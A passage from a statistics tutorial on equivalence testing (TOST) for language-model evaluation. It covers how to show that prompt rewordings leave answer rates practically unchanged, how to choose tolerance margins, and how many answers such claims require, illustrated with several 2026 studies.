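In the running example, the 90% interval goes from −2.6 to +10.6 points. Its upper end is above +10, so the test fails to show equivalence. Reporting the interval is more useful than reporting the verdict alone, because readers who would have chosen a different margin can check whether the interval falls within it.

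The margin can be asymmetric, and sometimes only one side matters. Lakens notes that a researcher can drop the lower bound and test only whether the effect is smaller than the upper bound. If the worry is that a rewording makes a model give dangerous advice more often, a large decrease would be welcome, so it is enough to test whether any increase is smaller than the upper bound.

### Four possible results

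Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 answers per phrasing and finds the same rates, 82% and 78%. The standard error falls to 1.8 points. The difference test now gives p = 0.025, so the phrasings differ significantly. They are also equivalent at a margin of 10 points, because the 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points, well inside ±10, and the TOST p-value is about 0.0004. The two results are compatible because the shift is probably not zero and almost certainly smaller than 10 points.

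With a margin of 5 points, the same data don't show equivalence. The observed shift is only 1 point below the upper limit, about half a standard error, so the TOST p-value is 0.29.

Lakens describes the four possible combinations of results when a researcher runs both tests. The table shows an example of each, with a margin of 10 points.

| Answers per phrasing | "Yes" rates | 95% interval | 90% interval | Difference test | Equivalence test |
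|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% and 79% | −2.5 to +4.5 | −2.0 to +4.0 | not significant | equivalent |
| 1,000 | 82% and 78% | +0.5 to +7.5 | +1.1 to +6.9 | different | equivalent |
| 1,000 | 82% and 70% | +8.3 to +15.7 | +8.9 to +15.1 | different | not shown |
| 200 | 82% and 78% | −3.8 to +11.8 | −2.6 to +10.6 | not significant | not shown |

An author who ran only the difference test would write "no significant difference" about both the 80%/79% result and the result with 200 answers, even though the first is good evidence that wording has little effect and the second is hardly evidence of anything.

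"Not shown" is also a weaker statement than "too large". With rates of 82% and 70%, the interval begins at 8.9 points, so the true shift could still be slightly below the margin. To show that a shift exceeds the margin, the whole interval has to lie outside it. For example, the 90% interval for the shift caused by the two full stops in "R.A. Fisher" is about 7.6 to 8.0 points, with 168,700 answers per phrasing. The two phrasings are therefore equivalent at a margin of 10 points, but the shift is too large at a margin of 5 points.

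### A real case of "different but equivalent"

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. Eight of the puzzle types, including Sudoku and Minesweeper, are the same in both languages except for the text around them. A program generates the puzzles with identical settings and inserts them into templates that the researchers wrote in each language, so the comparison is similar to a paraphrase study. Each model attempted 2,400 of these puzzles per language, and the researchers set an equivalence margin of ±10 percentage points in advance.

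For the 12 models that scored above 3% on the whole benchmark, English accuracy minus Korean accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points. All 12 passed TOST, and the largest p-value was 0.0003 after correction for multiple tests. That correction was stricter than necessary to claim that every model's accuracy is equivalent in the two languages, but it allows readers to draw that conclusion about any one model they pick out.

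For three of the puzzle types, the English and Korean versions contain the same puzzles, 900 per model. Choi and colleagues ran a paired TOST on these, and all 12 models passed. They also ran McNemar's test, a difference test for paired outcomes that uses only the puzzles a model solved in one language but not the other. By this test, four of the models (EXAONE-4.0, Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1) did significantly better in one language than in the other. Their gaps were at most 4.8 points, and Choi and colleagues describe these results as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

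On these 900 pairs, the evidence for the "equivalent" part of that verdict is stronger than the evidence for the "distinguishable" part. The McNemar p-values are uncorrected, and the smallest of the 12 is about 0.01. None of the four would be significant after the correction applied to the TOST results. The full set of puzzles gives better evidence of a difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of the 2,400 English puzzles and 44.5% of the Korean ones. The usual formula gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for the difference and a 90% interval of about 2.6 to 7.4 points. This difference would still be significant after the correction, so "different but equivalent" does hold for this model, though it would not hold at a margin of 5 points.

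Choi and colleagues were right to leave out the three weakest models. Llama-3.1-8B solved 2.3% of the puzzles in English and 1.2% in Korean, so it would pass easily, but only because accuracy that low can't fall by 10 points. This is also a concern, though a lesser one, for some of the models they kept. Llama 4 Maverick solved about 20% of the puzzles, so a 10-point fall would have halved its accuracy.

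The benchmark could detect large gaps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.3% in English and 5.7% in Korean on a cipher puzzle that uses the Roman alphabet in the English version and the letters inside syllable blocks in the Korean version. Because the two versions require different steps, they aren't translations of each other, and the gap doesn't count against the equivalence result. However, it does make an insensitive experiment a less likely explanation for the small gaps elsewhere.

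### Many questions: pairing and clustering

A study of many questions usually asks each one in both phrasings, so the test should be paired. Paired TOST computes the shift for each question, averages the shifts, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get the standard error.

Suppose a study has 100 yes/no questions. Some get "yes" almost always and others almost never, so the "yes" rates vary across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points under each phrasing. The rates under A and B correlate at r = 0.92, and the average shift is +1 point. The standard deviation of the shifts follows from the formula that Lakens uses for paired data:

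√(30² + 30² − 2 × 0.92 × 30 × 30) = 12 points

The standard error is therefore 12/√100 = 1.2 points. With a margin of 5 points, the upper statistic is (1 − 5)/1.2 = −3.3 and the lower is 5, so the test passes comfortably. If the researcher had treated the two sets of 100 rates as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 4.2 points and the upper statistic only −0.9, and the test would have failed because of differences between questions that have nothing to do with rewording.

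This test checks the average signed shift, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. To claim that every question stays within the margin, a researcher has to run TOST on each question, which requires many answers to each.

Pooling all the answers causes the opposite problem. Take 50 questions with 20 answers each per phrasing and an average shift of +4 points. Treating the 1,000 answers per phrasing as independent gives the familiar 90% interval of 1.1 to 6.9 points. But suppose the true shifts vary across questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. The study samples only 50 of those shifts and measures each with an error of about 13 points. As an estimate for questions of this kind, the average then has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and its 90% interval runs from −0.6 to +8.6 points. With a margin of 8 points, the pooled analysis would therefore show equivalence even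 though the correct analysis does not.

A bootstrap clustered by question handles this without a formula:

1. Draw 50 questions at random from the 50 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers to each drawn question together, under both phrasings, and compute the average shift.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the 90% interval.
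4. Claim equivalence if the interval lies inside ±δ.

With one shift per question, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the paired formula. It is more convenient when questions have several paraphrases each or come in families. The researcher then resamples whole families.

### The unit of analysis

The sample size under the square root in the standard error should be the number of units that the claim generalises over. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, ran an equivalence test on the wrong unit, as they acknowledge. They studied whether a prompt that encourages longer reasoning helps language models solve puzzles about rearranging a list. They had 5,000 puzzles per condition and ran each condition three times at temperature zero. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points across 12 models, and they reported equivalence within 5 points.

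Their TOST used only three numbers per condition, the average accuracy in each run. The runs used the same puzzles at temperature zero, so they differ mainly because of rounding effects on the servers. The standard error therefore measures hardware variation and gives almost no information about how the result would change with other puzzles. If all three runs had been identical, the standard error would have been zero, and any observed shift below 5 points would have passed the test with apparent certainty, even with only ten puzzles.

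Three observations are also too few for a bootstrap. One resample in 27, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest run drawn three times, so the 2.5th percentile is the lowest run. Guo and colleagues noticed this and reported standard deviations instead of bootstrap intervals.

They call the equivalence result suggestive and recommend a paired test on the individual puzzles. They couldn't run one because they hadn't recorded each puzzle's outcome under each prompt, which would have been easy to do. Their conclusion may well be right. GPT-4o, for instance, solved 28.3% of the harder puzzles with the standard prompt and 29.1% with the encouraging one. Even with only 1,000 puzzles per condition, an unpaired TOST on those rates would pass at a margin of 5 percentage points.

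### When the answers are nearly unanimous

The standard formula is unreliable when a model almost always gives the same answer. If all 200 answers to A and all 200 answers to B are "yes", the observed shift and its estimated standard error are both zero. The 90% interval shrinks to a single point and the test passes at any margin, even a thousandth of a percentage point, although 400 answers are clearly too few to establish equivalence that precisely.

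An exact calculation avoids the problem by using the probability of the observed counts directly. Suppose phrasing A always gets "yes" and phrasing B gets it 99% of the time, a shift of 1 point. All 200 answers to B would then be "yes" with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so this result is compatible with a 1-point shift. If B's rate were 98%, the probability would be 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02. The 200 unanimous answers therefore support equivalence at a margin of 2 points but not 1, and the smallest margin they support is about 1.5 points.

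A score test is a simpler alternative that also works when a few answers differ. It computes the standard error as if the true shift were δ, instead of using the observed rates, so the standard error is never zero. In this example it puts the dividing line at about 1.3 points. These methods agree closely with the standard formula when there are a few hundred answers, the margin is ordinary, and the rates are between roughly 10% and 90%. The difference matters most for rare answers, such as dangerous advice, where the margin has to be small and the counts are often zero.

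### More than two possible answers

For a question with k possible answers, the researcher can run TOST on each answer's share and claim equivalence if all k tests pass. This requires no correction for multiple testing because every test must pass (the intersection-union argument). If every share shifts by less than δ, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute shifts, is below kδ/2.

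That limit loosens as the number of options grows. With two options and a margin of 5 points, the distance is below 5 points. With ten options and the same margin, five could each gain almost 5 points while the other five each lose as much, so nearly 25 points of probability could move even though every test passes. To keep the total below 10 points with ten options, a researcher needs a margin of 2 points for each.

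Free-text answers have no fixed list of options. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, provide a test for comparing whole distributions that could be used here, though they did not develop it for language models. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items. Applied to two phrasings, the test would first turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The squared distance between the two answer distributions is then

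(average similarity of two answers to A) + (average similarity of two answers to B) − 2 × (average similarity of an answer to A and an answer to B)

The square root of this quantity is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Because the MMD is never negative, one one-sided test is enough. The null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least the margin θ, so rejecting it supports equivalence.

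Liu and Gandy offer two versions. The first treats the estimated squared distance as normally distributed, much as TOST does with the shift. It has more power, but with a small margin it can produce too many false findings of equivalence. This is because the normal approximation works when the true distance is well above zero but fails near zero, where a small margin lies.

The second version uses the triangle inequality. The true distance cannot exceed the observed distance plus the distance of each sample from the distribution it came from. The researcher estimates those two sampling errors by bootstrapping, and claims equivalence only if the observed distance is below θ by more than the errors could explain. This version controls false claims of equivalence better but has less power.

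The harder problem with text is that a margin in MMD has no obvious meaning. For yes/no answers, with a kernel that scores identical answers 1 and different answers 0, the MMD is √2 times the change in the share of yes answers, so a change of 10 percentage points gives an MMD of about 0.14. No such conversion exists for a kernel on sentence vectors, so a researcher would have to find out what the distances mean, for example by measuring them for rewordings that do change the question.

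### Tests that only look similar

Some tests include a tolerance θ but cannot establish equivalence, because their null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most θ. Liu and Gandy discuss these as robust tests. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the distance is larger than θ, so these tests are useful for ignoring trivial differences in large samples. But failing to reject it does not show that the distributions are close, just as failing to reject in an ordinary difference test does not show that they are the same.

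Suppose a model answers "yes" 17 times out of 20 to phrasing A and 13 times out of 20 to phrasing B. The observed shift is 20 points, twice the margin of 10. A test of the null hypothesis that the shift is at most 10 points gives a p-value of about 0.23, since 20 answers per phrasing are too few to rule that out. A careless writer might report that the shift was "not significantly larger than the margin". TOST on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.77, so it does not establish equivalence.

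Acharyya and colleagues developed the most elaborate test of this kind for rewording. Its null hypothesis is that a new phrasing's "yes" rate falls within the range of rates that a set of harmless rewordings produces. It is a composite null hypothesis, meaning that it covers many possible values instead of one. The user decides which rewordings are harmless. The procedure then has four steps:

1. In a small pilot, estimate the lowest and highest "yes" rates among the harmless rewordings.
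2. Given a total budget of answers, choose how many harmless rewordings to sample, how many answers to collect for each, and a threshold ε. An algorithm picks the combination with the best power among those that keep false alarms below a set level.
3. Collect the answers and find the harmless rewording whose observed rate is closest to that of the new phrasing.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if even this closest rate is more than ε away.

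They tried it on the question "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?" The 72 harmless rewordings varied his title and the form of his name, replaced "was a" with "worked as a", and replaced "statistician" with "biostatistician". The team collected 333,333 answers to each, then repeatedly drew samples from these for different budgets.

The test worked as intended. Changing "RA" to "R.A." led to far fewer rejections than with an ordinary difference test. Changing "statistician" to "eugenicist" led to frequent rejections even with small budgets. Changing "statistician" to "geneticist" alters the question less, and the test needed a large budget to detect that change reliably. Some of the rejections at small budgets are less trustworthy, because the 10% limit on false alarms was only guaranteed from a budget of 2 million answers.

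This design is good for showing that a change of meaning affects a model more than harmless rewording does, but the result for "R.A." should not be read as evidence that the model is stable. In one run with a budget of 5 million answers, the pilot put the harmless range at 89.8% to 100%, and the algorithm chose a threshold of 8.5 points. A new phrasing could then have a "yes" rate as low as about 81% without causing a rejection, nearly 20 points below some rewordings that also count as harmless.

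The test also becomes more lenient as the model becomes less stable. If harmless rewordings moved the "yes" rate anywhere between 10% and 90%, almost no new phrasing would fall outside that range, so the test would hardly ever reject. An equivalence test would fail such a model at any reasonable margin.

Audits of model updates can have the same weakness. An auditor might compare a model's behaviour before and after an update and raise an alarm if the data show a change larger than some tolerance. An alarm is good evidence of a change, but no alarm could mean either that the update was harmless or that the auditor collected too few answers. To certify the update as harmless, the auditor has to make "the change is at least as large as the tolerance" the null hypothesis and collect enough data to reject it.

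## Choosing the tolerance margin

The experiment with 1,000 answers per phrasing and "yes" rates of 82% and 78% showed equivalence at a margin of 10 percentage points but not at 5. The data show roughly how large the shift is and how much the answers vary, but the right margin depends on how someone will use the answers. A company that uses the model to sort customer emails might never notice a change of 6 points. A pollster who uses it to simulate survey respondents would care a great deal, because many elections are decided by less than that.

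Choosing the margin is therefore a judgement about consequences, and the researcher has to justify it. Researchers do this in several ways, each with a weakness.

### Ways to justify a margin

The most convincing way to justify a margin is to identify a decision that a larger shift would change. Suppose a company will release a model only if it refuses at least 95% of a set of dangerous requests, and the model refuses 98% of them in their original wording. A rewording that lowered the refusal rate by more than 3 percentage points would reverse the decision, so the margin is 3 points. Or suppose two models are 4 points apart on a leaderboard. A rewording that lowered the higher score by 2 points and raised the other by 2 would tie them, so the margin for each model is 2 points.

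A margin of this kind applies only to the decision it is based on. A company with a release threshold of 97% would need a margin of 1 point for the same model and requests. Many studies also are not meant to inform a particular decision, so researchers have to guess how readers will use the results.

The average score can also be a poor guide to the practical effect of a change. Zhang and Yang (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that grade research proposals in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3, the average score for 220 proposals moved by only 0.11 standard deviations, and the 95% interval included zero. But when the top 30% of proposals were selected by score, 39% of the selection changed. Rescoring with the same version also changes the selection a little, but switching versions added 35 percentage points to that. A researcher who worries about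 such selections should set the margin on the share of the selection that changes rather than on the average score.

Researchers can also set the margin as a fraction of the effect they are studying. They often test rewording because it might account for another finding. If a model agrees with one party's statements 12 percentage points more often than with the other's, a wording shift of 1 or 2 points cannot explain the gap. With a margin of a quarter of the effect, here 3 points, passing the equivalence test would show that any shift from rewording is too small to explain it.

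Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, used the whole effect as the margin instead of a fraction of it. They audited LatentMAS, a system in which several copies of a model work on a problem in turn. Instead of writing a message, each copy passes on its key-value cache, the internal record it builds while processing text. The developers credit the system's accuracy gains to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. To check this, Cheng and colleagues gave the receiving copy a cache from a different problem, which should have lowered accuracy if the specific thoughts mattered.

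The developers had reported an average gain of 2.8% over a version that communicates in text, so the audit used a margin of ±2.8 percentage points. The equivalence test passed for all seven pairs of Qwen3 model and benchmark. In one pair, accuracy was 93.68% with either cache.

This margin is easy to interpret, because passing the test means that the right cache contributes less than the gain the developers claimed for the system. But it is lenient. For the smallest Qwen3 model on grade-school maths problems, the right cache contributed 1.52 points, more than half of the claimed gain, and the test still passed. The margin was also larger than the gain claimed for any individual combination, which ranged from −1.6 to +2.3 points, so the cache's content could have produced the entire gain claimed for one of them without causing a failure. Cheng and colleagues used the average because the individual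 figures had no measure of uncertainty and a negative gain cannot serve as a margin. That is reasonable, but half of the average gain would have been a more persuasive margin.

Researchers can also take the margin from earlier work. The replication of the organic-food experiment set its margin at the effect that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. The idea is that if the true effect is smaller than this, the original experiment was too small to provide much evidence about it. This approach doesn't require researchers to judge how large an effect matters, but it gives a wide margin when the earlier study was small. If an earlier study of rewording collected 50 answers per phrasing and the "yes" rate was about 80%, the margin would be about 13 percentage points. With 500 answers per phrasing, it would be about 4.

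Another option is to set the margin at the shift that harmless rewordings typically cause. A test with this margin can only show that a new rewording shifts answers no more than harmless ones usually do, and the usual shift may be large. In the experiment on Ronald Fisher, the "yes" rates for the harmless rewordings spanned about 10 percentage points.

Finally, a researcher can base the margin on the budget, choosing the smallest one that gives a good chance of passing with the number of answers they can afford. Lakens allows this when researchers have no better basis for a margin. With 200 answers per phrasing, a "yes" rate near 80% and no true shift, an 80% chance of passing requires a margin of about 12 points. This calculation gives no evidence about whether a 12-point shift matters. Like the difference test, the method also rewards collecting less data, because a smaller sample allows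 a wider margin. Language model answers are cheap, so a tight budget rarely justifies using it.

### A fifth of a standard deviation

When none of these arguments is available, many researchers use a convention. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a difference of 0.2 standard deviations "small", and some studies use this as the margin. This lets researchers apply the same rule to scores on different scales. But a difference that is "small" in this sense can still matter, and the rule doesn't specify which standard deviation to use.

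*Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi et al., 2026) shows how much depends on that choice. It studies metrics that use a language model to grade the quality of scientific peer reviews. Reviewers increasingly use AI tools to polish their prose, so a good metric should give the same score to a review and to a reworded version with the same criticisms and recommendations. The dataset contains 674 human reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, and six language-model rewrites of each review, 4,044 in total.

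Three graduate students checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning in 50 pairs. In 94% of their judgements, the two versions would have given an author essentially the same feedback.

Amirshahi and colleagues tested 29 metrics from four earlier projects, with GPT-5-mini as the grading model. For each metric, they ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for a difference between the paired scores and a TOST for equivalence. They called a metric sensitive if the Wilcoxon test was significant, and robust if the TOST passed. Both tests used a threshold of 0.05/29 ≈ 0.0017 to correct for the number of metrics. The margin was 0.2 times the standard deviation of the paired differences (each rewrite's score minus the original's).

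They found 23 metrics sensitive to rewriting and only six robust. Some shifts were large. The RottenReviews project's overall score rose by an average of 5.6 points on a 0–100 scale, and another project's score for analytical depth fell by 1.2 points on a 1–10 scale. Few people would choose a margin wide enough to include these shifts, so the finding that many of the metrics respond to wording seems well supported.

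The six robust verdicts are less secure. Amirshahi and colleagues report that 24 of the 29 metrics kept the same classification when they repeated the analysis with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the grading model, but three of the five that changed were among the six robust ones.

The margin itself is a bigger problem, as these three metrics show.

| Metric | Scale | Average shift | Standard deviation of the differences | Margin | Verdict |
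|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance Alignment | 0 to 5 | +0.012 | 0.060 | 0.012 | not robust |
| Criticism | 0 to 1 | +0.017 | 0.166 | 0.033 | robust |
| Total Insights | a count | −0.356 | 4.577 | 0.915 | robust |

Criticism passed the equivalence test even though its scores moved by 1.7% of its scale, seven times as much as Relevance Alignment, which moved by 0.24% and failed. Criticism passed because its scores were more erratic, which widened its margin. The margin for Total Insights, which counts the insights in a review, was almost a whole insight because the counts for a review and its rewrite typically differed by between four and five.

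The differences vary more when the scores under the two wordings are less correlated, so under this rule a larger shift counts as negligible when the two sets of answers agree less. In the earlier paired example of 100 questions, the correlation was 0.92 and the differences had a standard deviation of 12 points, which would give a margin of 2.4 points. With no correlation, the margin would grow to 8.5 points.

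Suppose a metric returned a random number regardless of the review. Its average shift would be zero apart from noise, so with 960 pairs it would pass this test more than 99% of the time, however widely the numbers varied. With a fixed margin, the noisier of two such metrics would at least be less likely to pass, because noise widens the confidence interval, but here the margin widens with the interval. A metric that scored every rewrite exactly 0.001 higher than the original would fail with any amount of data, because its differences would have no spread and its margin would therefore be zero.

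More precise measurement can also turn a pass into a failure. Suppose most of the variation in Criticism came from randomness in the grading model. Scoring each review four times and averaging would roughly halve the standard deviation and cut the margin to 0.017. The same average shift of 0.017 would then fail, even though the metric and the rewrites were unchanged.

With this margin, the equivalence test also adds almost nothing to the difference test. Let d be the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For n pairs, the statistic of a paired difference test is d√n, and the statistic for TOST's upper one-sided test is (d − 0.2)√n. For 24 of the 29 metrics there were about 960 pairs, from 160 papers with six rewrites each. At that sample size, a paired t-test with the study's threshold finds a difference when |d| is above about 0.10, and TOST passes when |d|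 is below about 0.11. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks but behaves much like the t-test here. This explains why every metric came out as either sensitive or robust, never both or neither. With a different number of pairs, the two cutoffs would have been further apart.

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to try a different margin. At 3% of each scale's range, with the same correction for 29 tests, Criticism would fail. Relevance Alignment and a metric called Example, both of which had counted as sensitive only, would pass. Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness verdicts depend on the margin. They also conclude that metrics tied to concrete content are more stable than broad judgements of quality. That conclusion also depends at least partly on the margin, because Relevance Alignment is a broad judgement and moved less, relative to its scale, than most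 of the metrics they call robust.

A percentage of the scale is also an imperfect way to judge a shift. If nearly every review scores between 4.9 and 5.0 for relevance on a 0–5 scale, a shift of 0.012 could move a review past many others. In that case, comparing the shift with the differences between reviews is more informative.

*GENIE* (2026) uses a margin of this kind. GENIE measures how novel a story is by answering questions about its plot, setting, style and other features, then scoring how much the answers differ from those for a large collection of other stories. To check whether wording affected the scores, the researchers paraphrased 100 stories three times each and ran a TOST with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations of the original scores. Noise in the differences does not directly widen this margin. The scores for all six features passed, which means that paraphrasing changed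 them little compared with how much stories normally differ.

A margin of 0.2 standard deviations can lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether the standard deviation is that of the paired differences or of the original scores. *GENIE* also tested older measures of novelty, including one based on how well a collection of texts compresses with and without the story. Paraphrasing shifted this measure by only about 0.01, but so consistently that the shift equaled 1.25 standard deviations of the paired differences, more than six times the limit that Amirshahi and colleagues used. The measure still passed *GENIE*'s test because the original scores varied much more than the paired differences did.

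The margin that let the compression measure pass was probably too wide. The researchers also edited the stories' content, for example by moving the plot to a new setting. These edits are positive controls, changes that a good measure should detect. Relative to the spread of the differences, the compression measure changed less for every kind of content edit than for paraphrasing. A margin wide enough for the paraphrases to pass therefore also includes changes that the measure should detect. GENIE's own scores changed by about 0.01 on average under paraphrase and by 0.04 to 0.35 when the feature being scored was edited.

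Positive controls like these can supply a better margin than the convention does. If the smallest content change of interest moves a score by 0.04, a researcher could set the margin at half of that, 0.02, and explain why. A standardised margin has no such link to the subject, and it would be narrower for a collection of very similar stories because their scores would have a smaller spread. Researchers who use one should convert it into the original units so that readers can judge whether a shift of that size would matter.

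### How the verdict changes with the margin

Changing the margin can reverse a conclusion drawn from the same data. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, compared models instead of phrasings, but the effect is the same. They had 47 people rate how faithfully ten models' answers to 62 questions matched a reference answer. Eight of the models had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these eight models counted as equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, but only 24 pairs did with a margin of 3 points.

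A pair cannot pass if its observed difference is at least as large as the margin, so the published averages also limit how many pairs could pass with a 1-point margin. The table shows these results alongside those from the audit by Cheng and colleagues, who published 90% intervals that let readers apply narrower margins.

| Study | Margin | Comparisons that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Aledhari and colleagues | 5 points | 28 of 28 |
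| Aledhari and colleagues | 3 points | 24 of 28 |
| Aledhari and colleagues | 1 point | at most 14 of 28 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.8 points | 7 of 7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.4 points | 4 of 7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1 point | 2 of 7 |

The cache audit's figures for margins of 1.4 points and 1 point don't include the correction for multiple tests, which could only lower them. With a margin of half the gain the developers claimed, the audit's result would have been mixed.

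Zhang and Emu audited LatentMAS at about the same time with a margin of 1 point. According to Cheng and colleagues, that audit did not establish equivalence. The two teams also ran different numbers of repetitions, so the margin may not be the only reason their conclusions differed. But a reader who saw only "equivalent" in one paper and "equivalence not established" in the other could easily think the experiments produced conflicting evidence about how the system works.

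Choosing a narrower margin is not automatically more honest. It requires many more answers, and if the margin is far smaller than any difference that matters, the test will fail to show equivalence even for a stable model.

### Margins chosen after the results

Any set of answers will pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough. In the running example with 200 answers per phrasing, the 90% interval runs from −2.6 to +10.6 points. A researcher who had planned on a margin of 10 points could see this interval, decide that 11 points is also sensible, and report equivalence. The calculation would be correct, but the chance of falsely claiming that the shift is too small to matter would no longer be capped at 5%.

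Suppose the true "yes" rates for two phrasings are 82% and 74%, a shift of 8 points, and that any shift of 5 points or more matters for the claim. With 1,000 answers per phrasing and a fixed margin of 5 points, the researcher will wrongly report a negligible shift about once in 2,000 experiments. If the researcher is willing to raise the margin to 10 points whenever that produces a pass, this error rate rises to about 29%. If 15 points is also acceptable, it rises to 98%. The test still limits how often the researcher wrongly claims that a shift is below 15 points, but it no longer limits how often they wrongly call a shift negligible, because they have changed the meaning of "negligible" to fit the data.

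This can happen without any intent to cheat. Before seeing the data, a researcher might think margins of 5, 8 and 10 points are about equally defensible. Afterwards, the margin that gives a clear result will tend to look like the natural choice.

Researchers who did not set a margin in advance can report an exclusion bound instead, the smallest margin at which their data would pass. This is the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero, so for an observed shift d it equals

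|d| + 1.645 × SE

In the running example, the bound is 4.0 + 1.645 × 4.0 ≈ 10.6 points. With 1,000 answers per phrasing and the same rates, it is 6.9 points. Even though the bound comes from the data, it will exceed the size of the true shift in at least 95% of experiments.

Ferrara (2026) used this approach in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* to test whether language models detect changes to their own internal computation. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight models, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their responses with those from unaltered runs. The outcome was the AUROC, the probability that a model's response indicates a change more strongly in an altered run than in an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, and the exclusion bound was less than 0.15 percentage points from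 0.5.

The paper's formula adds 1.645 standard errors, for a test at the 5% level, to the AUROC minus 0.5, when it should add them to the absolute value of that difference. This doesn't affect the reported result, because the estimate was above 0.5. But with an AUROC of 0.490 and a standard error of 0.004, the printed formula would give an impossible negative bound of about −0.003 instead of the correct 0.017.

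This method "removes the choice of δ from our hands", as Ferrara writes, but readers must then choose a margin themselves before they can say whether the effect is negligible. That choice is easy here, because an advantage of 0.15 percentage points would be useless to anyone who wanted to monitor a model by asking it questions. The bound also applies only to the models' direct reports. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes/no answer in every scorable trial, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

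Zhang and Yang interpret such a bound more carefully. They say it rules out effects at least that large but is not a declaration of equivalence, because they had not chosen the smallest effect of interest in advance. In one experiment, they gave the old and new versions of a grading model identical facts about each proposal to see whether their scores would move closer together. The gap between the scores changed by 0.060 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.051, so the exclusion bound was 0.143 standard deviations.

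In another experiment, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of a Mistral model a short list of each proposal's known defects. The estimated effect on the gap, beyond that of a mismatched list, was −0.082, close to zero like the earlier estimate, but the standard error was about 0.21 and the exclusion bound was 0.427. They rightly say that readers should treat this result as inconclusive, because the data are compatible with an effect of four tenths of a standard deviation.

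An exclusion bound can still mislead if a researcher computes many bounds and reports only the smallest. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the smallest of 20 is more likely to be too low than the others. Reporting all the bounds avoids this problem.

### What to fix in advance

A researcher who wants to claim equivalence, and not just report a bound, should write down five things before anyone compares the answers:

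- **Quantity:** for example, the average signed shift, the average absolute shift, the churn, or the shift on every single question.
- **Scale:** percentage points or odds, original units or standard deviations. If the margin is in standard deviations, the plan should say which standard deviation and where its value comes from.
- **Margin:** a number for each direction, or for one direction if only an increase or a decrease would matter.
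- **Reason:** the decision, effect or earlier result behind the number, in enough detail for a critic to disagree with it.
- **Test:** the method, the significance level, the unit of analysis, the number of answers, the treatment of unreadable answers, and any correction for multiple tests.

For a study that compares several models on a set of yes/no questions, the plan might read: "We will call a model's answers practically unchanged by rewording, on average, if the 90% interval for the average shift in its 'yes' rate, from a bootstrap clustered by question, lies within ±3 percentage points. We chose this margin because the smallest difference between models that we interpret is 6 points, and opposite shifts of 3 points in two models would remove it." A claim about what a model believes would need a different reason and probably a different margin.

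A pilot study is useful for estimating how much the answers vary and how many to collect. It should not influence the margin, because a researcher who sees a 4-point shift in the pilot and then picks a margin of 6 points has still chosen the margin after seeing results.

The plan needs a date that others can check, for instance from a public registry. It also needs to include the margin, because preregistration does not help with equivalence claims without one. Zhang and Yang stored digital fingerprints of their prompts, settings and analysis code before each of six stages and logged 17 later amendments, but they did not specify a margin, so they could report only exclusion bounds.

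Cheng and colleagues fixed their margin and their correction for multiple tests beforehand, and kept to both when two results fell short. For a Mistral model, the 90% intervals on both benchmarks lay inside ±2.8 points, but the corrected p-values were 0.067, so they reported that equivalence was not established. A slightly wider margin would have made both results pass, and few readers would have questioned it if there had been no plan.

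If the margin turns out to be a poor choice, the researcher should still report the test result at that margin, then explain the problem and give the exclusion bound so that readers can apply their own margin.

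## How many answers and how many paraphrases the claim needs

Once researchers have chosen a margin, they can calculate how many answers the test needs before collecting any. Without this calculation, they may collect too few for the test to pass. Suppose a model answers "yes" about half the time and the margin is 10 percentage points. With fewer than 136 answers per phrasing, 1.645 standard errors are more than 10 points, so the test cannot pass even if both observed rates are exactly 50%.

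### One question in two phrasings

TOST passes when the observed shift is within δ − 1.645 × SE of zero. If the true shift is zero, sampling noise keeps the observed shift within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, the two distances have to be equal:

δ − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE

The standard error must therefore be δ/2.927. If both phrasings have the same "yes" rate p and get n answers each, SE² is 2p(1 − p)/n, so

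n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The squared sum is about 8.56. The table gives the rounded results for several margins.

| Margin | "Yes" rate 50% | 80% or 20% | 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 | 270 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,710 | 1,100 | 620 |
| 3 points | 4,760 | 3,040 | 1,710 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 6,850 | 3,850 |
| 1 point | 42,800 | 27,400 | 15,400 |

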